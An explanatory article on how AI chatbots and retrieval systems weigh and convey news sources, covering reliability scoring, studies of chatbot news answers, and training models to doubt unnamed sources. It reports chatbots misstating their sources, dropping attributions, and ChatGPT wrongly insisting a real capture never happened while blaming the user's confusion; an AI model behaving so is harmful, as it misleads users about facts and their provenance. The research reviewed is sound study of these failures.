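Government pages may deserve a high prior on vaccine safety, but in political news the government is often the subject of the story and has reasons to deny a leak. These values would have given the White House's denials a higher prior than The Washington Post's reporting on Watergate.

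The low prior also penalizes unknown sources heavily. Similarity can't exceed 1, so an unknown source can't score more than 0.35, and any established news page with a similarity above 0.47 will outrank it. Unknown sources have a lower prior than users' posts, so a page's score can fall just because the software failed to classify it. The Admiralty Code avoids this mistake by giving unknown sources a separate grade.

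Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the formula with ten medical questions and 120 documents. Ten of the documents contained false or misleading claims that the researchers had written to match the questions closely. The average number of relevant documents in the top five rose from 2.4 to 3.6, but a document counted as relevant just for being about the right topic. The formula doesn't measure relevance any better than before, so the number probably rose because documents on the right topics tended to come from highly rated types of source.

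The formula did much less to keep out the false documents. Their average number in the top five fell from 1.6 to 1.4. The number fell for four questions, rose for two and stayed the same for the other four. This is a weak result, because the system had information showing that every false document came from a user or an AI, and both source types had low priors.

On the open web, a person or program has to decide what type of source each page is. A program that accepted the Kalamazoo Beacon's own label and treated it as established news would give it 0.75, the same as a newspaper with a hundred reporters, while one that classified it as unknown would give it 0.35. The score therefore depends on a classification that the formula doesn't provide. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge this problem, and their system was worse at keeping out false documents that carried a more respectable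 label.

Even with correct labels, a prior is the same for everything from one source. The Courier's report of a public council vote would have the same λ as its story about the minister, which relies on one unnamed person.

### Learning which sources are reliable

A system can also learn its scores from experience. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, describe one that starts with a reliability score for each source and changes it after every answer that draws on that source's documents. If the answer is correct, the score rises by an amount that depends on how much the source's document contributed. If the answer is wrong, it falls by that amount. The system then ranks documents using a weighted average:

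final score = (1 − α) × relevance + α × reliability

Here α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight reliability gets. The system keeps the reliability scores on a blockchain, a shared public record, so no single company can secretly change them.

Lu and colleagues tested this on six collections of Wikipedia documents, replacing correct answers with wrong ones to a different extent in each. With two small Llama models, their system performed 10.7% better than a conventional one that used the same unreliable documents.

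A system that learns the scores does not have to guess them, and a new site could earn a good one. But the score is a running total rather than a success rate, so it can favour sources that the system uses often. If every document counts equally, a source that contributes to 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones gains 20 points, while one that contributes to ten correct answers and no wrong ones gains ten.

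It is also hard to know which answers about news were correct. Nobody can grade an answer about the Harwick closure until the finance ministry decides, which may be months after people ask. The system can use feedback from users instead, but McCann's supporters might mark a flattering answer as correct without checking it.

### Scoring individual facts

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores individual facts instead of sources. The system breaks each document into triples, which are statements with a subject, a relationship and an object. A language model then rates each triple from 0 to 10. The rating depends first on whether the subject and object exist, and then on whether the relationship between them is real. For example, Albert Einstein and the Nobel Prize in Physics are both real, but Einstein wasn't the first person to receive the prize. The system combines this rating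 with the triple's relevance and links the best triples into a chain that answers the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and added a false document written by a language model for each question. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 questions from one of the three collections they used:

| Method | Answers that exactly matched the correct one |
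|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, no false document | 49.9% |
| Ordinary RAG, one false document | 19.3% |
| Excluding documents with low ratings from a model | 38.6% |
| ReliableRAG, with ratings from a model | 40.3% |
| ReliableRAG, with ideal ratings | 53.4% |

One false document made the answers much worse, and using the ratings recovered much of the loss. But when the ratings came from a model, excluding whole documents worked almost as well as rating individual facts. ReliableRAG's advantage was much larger with ideal ratings, which nobody would have for real news.

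Rating facts separately is useful for news because one article can contain both solid and doubtful claims. But the evaluating model rates a statement by whether it sounds true, without considering who made it or how they knew. This can work for old facts about Einstein, which were probably in its training data. It is much less useful for the claim that the transport minister wants to close the Harwick line, because the minister and the line both exist and the claim is plausible whether or not it is true. A surprising but true report, such as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, might get a low rating for the same reason that some chatbots denied it.

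Breaking text into triples could also remove the details a reader needs to judge a leak. For example, the triple "The minister / wants to close / the Harwick line" leaves out both the person familiar with the plans and the condition that the finance ministry agrees.

### Ratings by journalists

NewsGuard employs journalists to rate websites on nine criteria. In May 2026, it began showing these ratings beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite, but only to people who install its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month. The ratings can change whether a reader believes an answer, but they don't affect the answer itself because neither chatbot has adopted them. When ChatGPT cited the Russian state news agency TASS about Ukrainian border crossings, for example, the extension showed a score of 15 out of 100, according to NewsGuard (2026).

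NewsGuard also has its own chatbot, which draws only on the roughly 12,000 sites that NewsGuard considers generally reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated. This should exclude a site like the Beacon, which was too new to have earned a good rating. It would also exclude accurate reports on any site that NewsGuard had rated poorly or hadn't yet rated.

Site ratings work only if a system correctly identifies the site. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in tests NewsGuard published in September 2025, chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda sites made to look like them. A high rating for the real publication would then make the propaganda look more credible.

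Ratings by journalists are probably better evidence than a rough category such as "established news", because the journalists have examined the particular site. But each site gets a single score, which covers both its best-sourced and worst-sourced stories. The score is also the same for all its reporters, even though their accuracy can vary widely, as it did among Wall Street Journal reporters who covered takeover rumours.

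### Which source a model follows when two disagree

A model may favour some types of source without being told to. Wan and colleagues found in 2024 that models' choices between conflicting pages depended more on relevance than on signs of credibility, but they didn't test whether it mattered who had supplied the evidence. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* using 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

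Schuster and colleagues used 373 invented people, places, organisations and other subjects, so that the models couldn't know the answers from training. For each question, a model received two tables about the same subject that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to choose between them. They made 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, because models can favour whichever table comes first.

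The sources were also invented. They included newspapers with names like "The [place] Herald", government offices such as a civil registry, people with common American names, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. To measure the effect of a source, Schuster and colleagues compared the probability of an answer with and without the sources' names:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources − probability of answer A without sources

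Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If this rises to 58% when A comes from a newspaper and B from a social media account, the model's preference for the newspaper is 8 percentage points.

Across the 13 models, government sources ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media accounts. Eleven models favoured both types of institution over both of the other source types. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's academic title or age made little difference.

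All the models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, preferred a government source to no source by 29.6 points, but preferred a government source to a social media account by only 3.4 points. Whether a source was named affected this model's preference far more than how good the source was. A random account name could therefore make a claim look almost as well sourced as a government record, and the model might prefer a stranger's post to a careful newspaper's unattributed sentence. However, news pages don't normally carry the words "No source available", and a simple absence of attribution may have a weaker effect.

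The models usually chose an answer even when they could reply "Can't be answered", a reasonable reply since nothing showed which table was right. OLMo-2-32B gave that option an average probability of 0.2%, whether or not the tables had sources. Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59% without sources and 46% with them.

Models don't always follow the source they say is more credible. Schuster and colleagues compared models' direct answers about credibility with their choices between tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the direct answers showed the same preference more strongly, but in 38 they showed the opposite preference. A company that tests its model only by asking about credibility could miss these reversals.

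### When repetition beats the better source

Repetition easily overrode the models' usual ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues gave them one table from a government office and a conflicting one from social media, then added support for the social media version in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
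| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts, named together above a single table | 6.2 points |

When the social media table appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's, even if both copies came from the same account. When two accounts shared a single copy, the models still favoured the government's table. This is almost the reverse of sensible reasoning, because only a second account could add independent evidence. Most models also favoured a table with no source over a sourced one when the unsourced table was repeated.

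Schuster and colleagues then told the models to consider the sources' credibility and not to let repetition influence their choice. This helped, but it usually didn't fully restore the original preferences.

They had more success with additional training, which they tried only on Gemma-3-4B. They kept one copy of the model unchanged and recorded its answer probabilities when each table appeared once. They then trained a second copy to give the same probabilities when one of the tables appeared twice. Another part of the training, weighted at 20%, kept the second copy's answers the same when no table was repeated. They trained on newspapers and individuals and tested on government offices and social media accounts, so the model couldn't just memorise how to treat each type of source.

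The trained model also received an instruction to consider credibility. These are its average results over seven training runs:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Change when the table with no source appears twice | 45.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |
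| Change when the social media table appears twice | 33.2 points | 7.2 points |

The original model favored a repeated table with no source over a government table by about 16 points. After training, it favored the government table by about 12 points, but by only about 2 when the repeated table came from social media.

This training makes a model more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, because it preserves whatever preferences the model started with, including any undeserved preference for official sources. Schuster and colleagues don't claim that their ranking is the right one, and they write that no ranking suits every situation. They cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda. A rule that always ranked newspapers above individuals would have wrongly favored Pravda.

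The models in this study are now old and fairly small, and they had to answer without reasoning step by step, so the best current models may behave differently. Each table came from a named source or from none. No newspaper quoted an unnamed person, the kind of source that causes the most difficulty in news, so the results can't show whether a model would give more weight to "an official who attended the meeting" than to "a source".

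## Can a model tell how a claim is sourced, and does its answer say so?

Even if a search system ranks the Courier's original story first, the model still has to work out from the article who made the claim about the Harwick line and how they knew, and then include this in its answer to the commuter. In tests from 2025, models usually identified the type of source an article quoted but often missed the text explaining why the source was worth quoting. Chatbots also restated other people's claims as fact.

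A link to the article doesn't solve this problem, because only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The number of people affected is also growing. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, as reported in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026).

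### Finding the sources in an article

In *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026) of Santa Clara University tested how well 13 models could identify the sourcing in 43 news articles. Trained students marked every statement that a reporter could only have got from a source, making 645 annotations. For each statement, they recorded the type of source, the source's name and title, and the writer's justification for including the source. The models received the same definitions and did the same task at least three times per article.

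These are the results for seven of the models, including the best and worst at finding statements and justifications:

| Model | Found the sourced statement | Identified the type of source | Found the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 89% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 88% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 91% | 39% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 77% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 90% | 41% |
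| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 91% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 92% | 49% |

The models usually identified statements that contained "said" or "according to" and a named source. They more often missed indirect speech and unnamed groups. For example, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a large Llama model all missed a sentence that began "Several of them said they were confused by the arrests". A program that relied on their annotations would have no record that this claim came from a source.

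The 13 models identified the type of source correctly 88% to 93% of the time. This is harder than checking for a name, because the models had to distinguish anonymous sources from unnamed spokespeople. However, 60% of the statements came from named people, who are easy to classify.

The scores for type and justification seem to cover only the statements that a model had already found, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't have classified 92% of all the statements correctly after missing 38% of them. If so, Claude 4 Sonnet would have found both the statement and its justification in only about 43% of cases, because it found 77% of the statements and 56% of the justifications for those. The figure for Llama 4 Maverick would be about 19%.

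### Why the justification matters most for unnamed people

When a source is anonymous, the justification may be the only sign of how the source knows the claim is true. In the benchmark, all 17 statements from anonymous sources came with a justification, compared with 56% of statements from named people, so a model that ignores justifications would lose information about every anonymous statement but only some of the named ones.

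A New York Times article reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about a research paper. The newspaper explained that its reporters had viewed an email in which Altman made the complaint to colleagues. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the large Llama model all missed this justification. Without it, readers can't tell whether the reporters saw Altman's own words or heard about the complaint from somebody else.

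The models did best when the justification was right next to the statement, and often returned nothing when it was in a different paragraph. The models in the benchmark had the whole article, so chatbots may do even worse if they receive only the chunk with the claim.

The benchmark probably underestimates how well the models understood the articles, because the correct justification was sometimes debatable. One article about voting rights quoted a man named King. The students chose a passage about when he would first be able to vote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a description of him as a former felon who had regained his voting rights, and the researchers marked this wrong, although it also explains why a reporter would interview him. When two students separately annotated the same six articles, they agreed less on justifications (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on the other categories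 (about 0.95 or higher).

A justification also doesn't always show how a source knows something. The earlier paper *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (Vincent, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines justifications to include any connection between the source and the story. "A longtime critic of the minister" could qualify, but it explains the source's point of view and not how the source knows what the minister said on Tuesday. The paper tested six models on 34 articles and also found that justifications were especially hard to spot.

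The larger problem is that only 17 of the annotated statements, or 2.6%, involved anonymous sources, and the published scores combine all types of source. A model could get every anonymous source wrong and still lose fewer than three percentage points. The results therefore don't show how well any of these models handles anonymous sourcing.

The models are also out of date, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning. Today's models are much more capable and would probably do better, but newer models didn't always beat older ones in this test. GPT-5, for example, found fewer sourced statements than GPT-4.1. Vincent and colleagues planned to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 next, and to add articles with more anonymous sources.

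### What chatbots tell their users about sources

A model can understand an article's sourcing and still leave it out of the answer. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest studies of chatbots' news answers. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, then rated 2,709 answers.

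The journalists recorded a "significant issue" when a problem could materially mislead the user. Significant sourcing issues included claims the cited page didn't support, answers with no sources, and false or uncheckable statements about where information came from.

| Assistant | Significant sourcing issue | Significant issue of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
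| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

Gemini raised the average considerably. It gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made a wrong or unverifiable claim about its sources. In one answer about fires in Los Angeles, it repeatedly credited CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links led to CBC. The journalists began each question with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", which may have led Gemini to mention the broadcaster without using its articles.

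The 31% doesn't measure how often chatbots fail to say that a source is anonymous. Suppose an answer contains the sentence "The minister wants to close the Harwick line if the finance ministry agrees", with a link to the Courier. The linked page supports the sentence, so a journalist might find no sourcing issue, even though the answer leaves out that the claim came from one unnamed person. Few of the study's questions depended on leaks, and others asked where Elon Musk is from and how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

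The study's check on whether answers separated opinion from fact comes closer, and 6% of the answers had a significant issue with this. Copilot, for example, presented the White House's explanation of how it had calculated its tariffs as fact, although several economists had disputed it. But a leak is usually a factual claim, not an opinion, so this check could miss it too.

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, which accompanies the study, has a more useful standard, that answers should convey how much certainty each statement deserves. This standard falls under "providing context", where 14% of the answers had a significant issue, but that figure also includes problems such as missing facts and points of view. None of the 14 sourcing failures listed in the toolkit is specifically about leaving out that a claim in a news article came from an unnamed person.

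Some of the examples do involve unattributed or unidentified sources:

- Perplexity named five children of Vladimir Putin without citing a source for them. CBC's journalist noted that the public has only rumours and speculation about Putin's family.
- ChatGPT cited a discussion on the website Reddit to explain why some people in eastern Germany were attracted to the far-right party AfD. Contributors to Reddit are often unidentified sources.
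- Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk's appeal to extremist groups to a Wikipedia page. Wikipedia had credited "some media outlets" and cited a Le Monde article behind a paywall, so a reader without a subscription couldn't find out who originally made the claim.
- Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that he was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance.

The last example shows that an answer can mention a source and still mislead readers about who the source is. "Commentator" is accurate but leaves out the relationship readers would most want to know.

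Chatbots were already improving quickly. The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, and between the two rounds the share of its answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Problems with separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The comparison is rough because the BBC used paid versions of some assistants the first time and free versions the second. A full repeat with newer models would be valuable, but it may not have been done by July 2026, when Advanced Television still cited the October 2025 figures in its coverage of an EBU event.

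### How qualifiers disappear

News articles contain many short phrases that limit what the reporter vouches for. "Alleged" means nobody has proved an accusation. "According to two officials" identifies who made a claim. "If the finance ministry agrees" is a condition that forms part of the claim itself.

Models sometimes remove attributions and hedges even when they have been given the source document. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found that AI tools answering questions about a set of documents turned tentative or attributed statements into definite ones. In some cases, a news article quoted a source's concerns and the model stated them as its own claims. The paper calls this "attribution drift" and found it both in tools that searched for relevant passages and in those that received the documents directly, so better search alone wouldn't fix it.

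The problem in that study is harder to notice because the tools weren't mainly inventing facts. Every name and number in an answer may match the article while the answer omits who said it. The researchers' list of error types had no specific category for lost attribution, so they often filed these cases under "miscellaneous". They suggest adding such a category. Until more studies do, we will have little good evidence on how often summaries drop words such as "alleged".

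A common way of checking summaries could also overlook lost attribution. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) asks evaluators whether they could accurately put "according to the news article" in front of a summary. Applied to the Courier's story, this test gives different results for two kinds of omission:

| Summary | With the test phrase in front | Likely result |
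|---|---|---|
| "The Harwick line will close in March." | "According to the news article, the Harwick line will close in March." | Fails, because the Courier reported only what the minister wants |
| "The minister wants to close the Harwick line in March if the finance ministry agrees." | "According to the news article, the minister wants to close the Harwick line in March if the finance ministry agrees." | Probably passes, although the person familiar with the plans has disappeared |

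The test is useful for checking whether a summary matches the article, but a matching summary can still make it look as though the newspaper or the chatbot vouches for a claim that depends on one unnamed person.

Models can also replace a precise qualifier with a vague one. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey used a forecasting model to estimate a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. According to the EBU and BBC, Perplexity gave the range and added that the figures had not been officially confirmed. That made an early forecast sound like a death toll awaiting confirmation.

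### One report and three summaries

Suppose the Courier finds a second official who was at the Harwick meeting and publishes this invented passage:

"The transport minister wants to close the Harwick line in March if the finance ministry agrees, according to two officials who attended a meeting with her on Tuesday. They asked not to be named because they feared losing their jobs. The ministry denied that it had made any decision."

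A chatbot could summarise it in at least three ways:

| Summary | Who made the claim? | How do they know? | Does anyone dispute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The transport minister wants to close the Harwick line in March if the finance ministry agrees." | Perhaps the minister herself, in public | Readers have no reason to ask | Apparently not |
| "The transport minister reportedly wants to close the Harwick line in March if the finance ministry agrees." | Somebody other than the chatbot | Unknown | Unknown |
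| "Two officials who attended a meeting on Tuesday told the Courier that the transport minister wants to close the Harwick line in March if the finance ministry agrees. The ministry denies that it has made any decision." | Two officials, through the Courier | They were at the meeting | The ministry denies having decided |

The plain statement may well be true, but it misleads readers about its source. They could reasonably assume that the minister had announced her plan. If she later says she never wanted to close the line, they will think she has changed her mind, when the officials may have misunderstood her or lied.

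A chatbot that writes "reportedly" at least warns readers that it isn't vouching for the claim. But the same word would fit a rumour on an aggregator, a stranger's post and an account from two people who were present, so it casts the same doubt on all three. If a chatbot adds the word to every news story, readers will probably learn to ignore it.

The longest version lets readers do much of the reasoning themselves. They can see that the officials heard the minister directly. They can also see that there were two officials, which makes one person's mistake a less likely explanation for the story, though the two may share a motive. Naming the Courier also helps readers spot repetition, because another site that cites "two officials at Tuesday's meeting" may well be repeating the same story.

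The wording of the denial also matters, because the ministry denied having made a decision, which is consistent with the minister wanting to close the line. A summary that ended with "the ministry denies the report" would create a contradiction that isn't in the article. One that left out the denial might make the closure seem more settled than it is.

The full version is 21 words longer than the plain one. The extra length is fine when the user has asked about the closure, but it would be too much for every detail in a long answer. A chatbot can save space by leaving out the reason for anonymity, since fear of losing a job doesn't show how the officials know. "Two officials at the meeting told the Courier" keeps most of the useful information in eight words.

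A model can't supply details that the newspaper left out. If the Courier had credited only "sources", the most accurate summary would be "The Courier reports this, citing unnamed sources it does not describe." Changing "sources" to "officials" would make the report look stronger than it is. Calling the report "unverified" would suggest, without evidence, that the Courier hadn't checked it.

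## Does teaching a model to doubt unnamed sources make it reject true reports?

A company whose chatbot repeats rumours might train it to rely less on unnamed sources. This could help the model tell true reports from false ones, or it could just make the model accept fewer claims of any kind. Nobody seems to have trained a model this way and counted the true reports it then rejected. But researchers have taught people to spot misinformation and trained models to resist persuasion, and some of this training did make them reject true claims.

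### Judging better or believing less

Suppose a model reads 1,000 claims from unnamed sources, and 900 of them are true. Before training, it accepts 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. After training, it accepts 75% of the true claims and 15% of the false ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True claims rejected | 90 | 225 |
| False claims accepted | 30 | 15 |
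| Total errors | 120 | 240 |

The model now accepts half as many falsehoods, but it makes twice as many errors overall. It is no better at telling true claims from false ones, since its acceptance rates for the two still differ by 60 percentage points.

Users would struggle to notice that the model rejects 135 more true reports after training, because those reports don't appear in its answers. Its answers also look slightly more reliable, because the share of accepted claims that are false falls from 3.6% to 2.2%.

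If training had lowered acceptance of false claims to 15% without affecting true ones, total errors would have fallen to 105, and the model would have been better at telling true claims from false ones. Instead, the result in the table is mostly a shift towards disbelief.

In this example, the shift towards disbelief lowers acceptance by 15 points for both true and false claims, so it reduces errors if most of the claims are false and increases them if most are true. Only a third of newspaper takeover rumours led to a bid. For 1,000 claims like those, the same training would cut errors from 233 to 183. A company that tested its model only on takeover rumours might therefore approve training that made the model worse at ordinary news.

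Some errors also matter more than others. After the training in the table, the model rejects nine more true claims for every falsehood it stops. That might be worthwhile for accusations of murder, but it probably isn't for reports of railway closures.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate discrimination from disbelief. In this theory, a reader gives every claim a score for how true it seems and believes any claim above a cut-off. Better discrimination moves the scores of true and false claims further apart, while disbelief raises the cut-off.

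To measure discrimination, researchers ask people to rate claims, often from 1 to 7, and work out the results for every possible cut-off. They summarise these as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher rating than a random false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A common measure of disbelief is:

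bias = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

H is the share of true claims that a person believes, and F is the share of false claims that they believe. The result runs from −1 for a person who believes everything to 1 for a person who believes nothing. In the example above, it rises from −0.59 to 0.31.

### Teaching people to spot misinformation

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each person in the six test groups saw two Facebook posts that fact-checked a claim, gave tips on reading news, or covered the problem of misinformation. A seventh group was the control. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale.

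In the United States, fact-checks lowered belief in the false statements by about 0.35 points. Four of the six kinds of post also made people doubt the true statements more, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. The results in Poland were similar, but Hong Kong showed no reliable effects. Only the American fact-checks improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones.

Tips on spotting bias in the news, the closest of these to a lesson about doubting sources, increased doubt about true statements in both the United States and Poland without reliably reducing belief in false ones. Tips modelled on Facebook's advice for spotting fake news were the only posts that didn't reliably increase doubt about true statements in either country. In an *Author Correction*, the researchers disclosed funding from Facebook's owner, Meta.

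Hoes and colleagues argue that even a small rise in general scepticism can do more harm than good, because most people see far more reliable news than misinformation. Their results are limited, since they used only five statements and made up the false ones. The effects had also disappeared when they surveyed the Americans again a week later. A model's training doesn't wear off in a week, so a similar effect in a chatbot could last until the company retrained it.

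Researchers disagree more sharply about games that teach people to recognise misinformation. In Bad News, the player pretends to be a fake news creator and gains followers by using six techniques, such as spreading conspiracy theories and impersonating people. Go Viral! is a shorter version about COVID-19. Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable afterwards. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these studies. These are some of their results:

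| Players | AUC before and after | Bias before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 13,564 players of Bad News | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| 96 players of Bad News | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| 58 players of Bad News | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| 151 players of Go Viral! | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |

Disbelief rose clearly in all four groups, while discrimination barely changed. The largest study found a small gain in discrimination, but its true headlines were so well known that players had already rated them close to the maximum. The Go Viral! players also improved, but a comparison group that hadn't played the game improved too, from 0.84 to 0.86.

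The choice of headlines may explain some of the extra disbelief. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, a paper by researchers who defend the game, reports that belief in real news fell slightly in the first experiment. In the second, it fell for one set of headlines and rose for another.

The main reply to the reanalysis is a much larger study by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025). *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved discrimination, and that participants did not become more sceptical overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the reanalysis.

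Two months later, *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reported a new test with 150 Indian participants. An earlier Indian study had found a solid improvement, but all its participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the later headlines may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave half of their participants the sets in reverse order. The AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and disbelief didn't reliably change either.

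This new test could have missed a small improvement, and it used only two true headlines in each set. Both sides have a stake in the argument. Sander van der Linden worked on the larger analysis and co-wrote the first evaluation of Bad News, and two members of Seabrooke's team wrote the critical reanalysis. The larger analysis is better evidence that this kind of teaching can work in general, but the case for Bad News in particular is weaker.

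Seabrooke and colleagues suggest reasons why the game might not help players tell true news from false. It mainly teaches them to recognise false news and teaches them little about recognising true news. The techniques it warns about also appear in good journalism, since reputable newspapers sometimes publish polarising coverage. Unnamed sources are similarly unreliable as a warning sign, because they appear in both invented stories and accurate exclusives.

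Telling people whether their judgements were right may help. Seabrooke and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,558 people in which those who did feedback exercises after playing the game Bad News got better at telling true news from false, while those who only played it didn't. The improvement was tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations.

The most encouraging recent trial taught people about persuasion instead. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, identified common tactics, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, in 214,646 fact-checked claims. They then divided 749 American adults into five groups. One group learned about these tactics and read a short reminder that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. The other groups received only part of this briefing, a prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing.

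Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 to 5.09 on a seven-point scale. When people didn't know the topic, the gap between their ratings of true and false claims was 0.42 points wider with the full briefing than with no briefing. Across all claims, the gap was only 0.23 points wider, which could be chance. So the briefing did no measurable harm to belief in true claims, but it helped people tell true claims from false ones only when the topic was unfamiliar.

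### Teaching models to resist

Guo and colleagues gave the same briefings to language models. They used 240 false claims written by GPT-4o and 40 true ones from news outlets and official sources, all about events after October 2023, when the main model's training data ended. The models rated each claim from 1 to 7 while playing the part of various American adults.

The full briefing worked well for GPT-4o-mini. Its average rating rose from 4.03 to 4.69 for true claims and fell from 3.25 to 2.63 for false ones. But the reminder turned out to be essential for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are its results for claims it said it had no factual basis to judge:

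| Briefing | Gap between ratings of true and false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Persuasion tactics | 0.44 |
| Persuasion tactics and the reminder | 1.96 |

Without the reminder, the model's average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims didn't fall. It had learned to treat persuasive writing, which true news stories also use, as a sign of falsehood. A model that learned to associate "sources said" with falsehood might make the same mistake.

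The size of the gains is less certain. Because GPT-4o wrote every false claim, the briefing may have helped the models recognise AI writing as well as falsehood. The two models were also given instructions rather than trained, and neither model is current. Notes and filters meant to stop models from counting copies of a claim as confirmation also made some models reject true claims.

Training can produce a stronger version of this effect. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two models debate trivia questions. They gave each reply a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of every reply that followed from it, and then trained other models to prefer the higher-scoring of two possible replies. One version learned only from examples where the model should have stood firm, another only from examples where it should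 have changed its mind, and a third from equal numbers of both.

They then tested each version in two ways. In one, an opponent argued for a false answer. In the other, the model answered a trivia question and the user replied, "I don't think so. Are you sure?" These are the averages for Llama-3.1-70B:

| Training | Adopted the false answer | Correct before the challenge | Correct after the challenge |
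|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 73% | 40% |
| Only to accept | 86% | 65% | 56% |
| Only to resist | 15% | 44% | 43% |
| Both | 23% | 73% | 73% |

The model trained to resist looks best when judged by the first column of results alone. It also held its position when challenged, but that position was wrong more than half the time. Its scores varied greatly across three training runs, so one bad run may have lowered the average.

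Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested the models on debates where half of the arguments were right and half were wrong. The version trained only to resist arguments rejected too many good ones. Training on examples of both resisting and accepting arguments raised average accuracy from 49% to 64% across three models.

Training for news should therefore include true reports from unnamed sources and penalise the model for rejecting them. But balanced examples may not be enough for surprising news. The balanced model changed its answer when that answer seemed unlikely and the alternative seemed plausible. That is sensible for trivia, where the model has probably seen the right answer before, but a true report that foreign troops have captured a president can seem very implausible to a model whose training data ended a year earlier.

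### Why ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture

Hours after Maduro's capture, WIRED asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." According to an account quoted by Slashdot, it suggested that the user was confused by "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Perplexity also denied the capture and wrote that such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

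Claude and Gemini correctly said that the US had captured Nicolás Maduro. According to a repost of WIRED's article *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude first answered that it had no information about a capture, and that none had happened as of January 2025, when its training data ended. It then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events.

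ChatGPT got the answer wrong mainly because it didn't search. Its training data ended in September 2024, so it couldn't have known about the capture otherwise. CJR reports that when the Tow Center asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. But Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, found that OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem within a couple of hours, so the fix may explain the later correct answer. Either way, ChatGPT answered correctly once it had searched.

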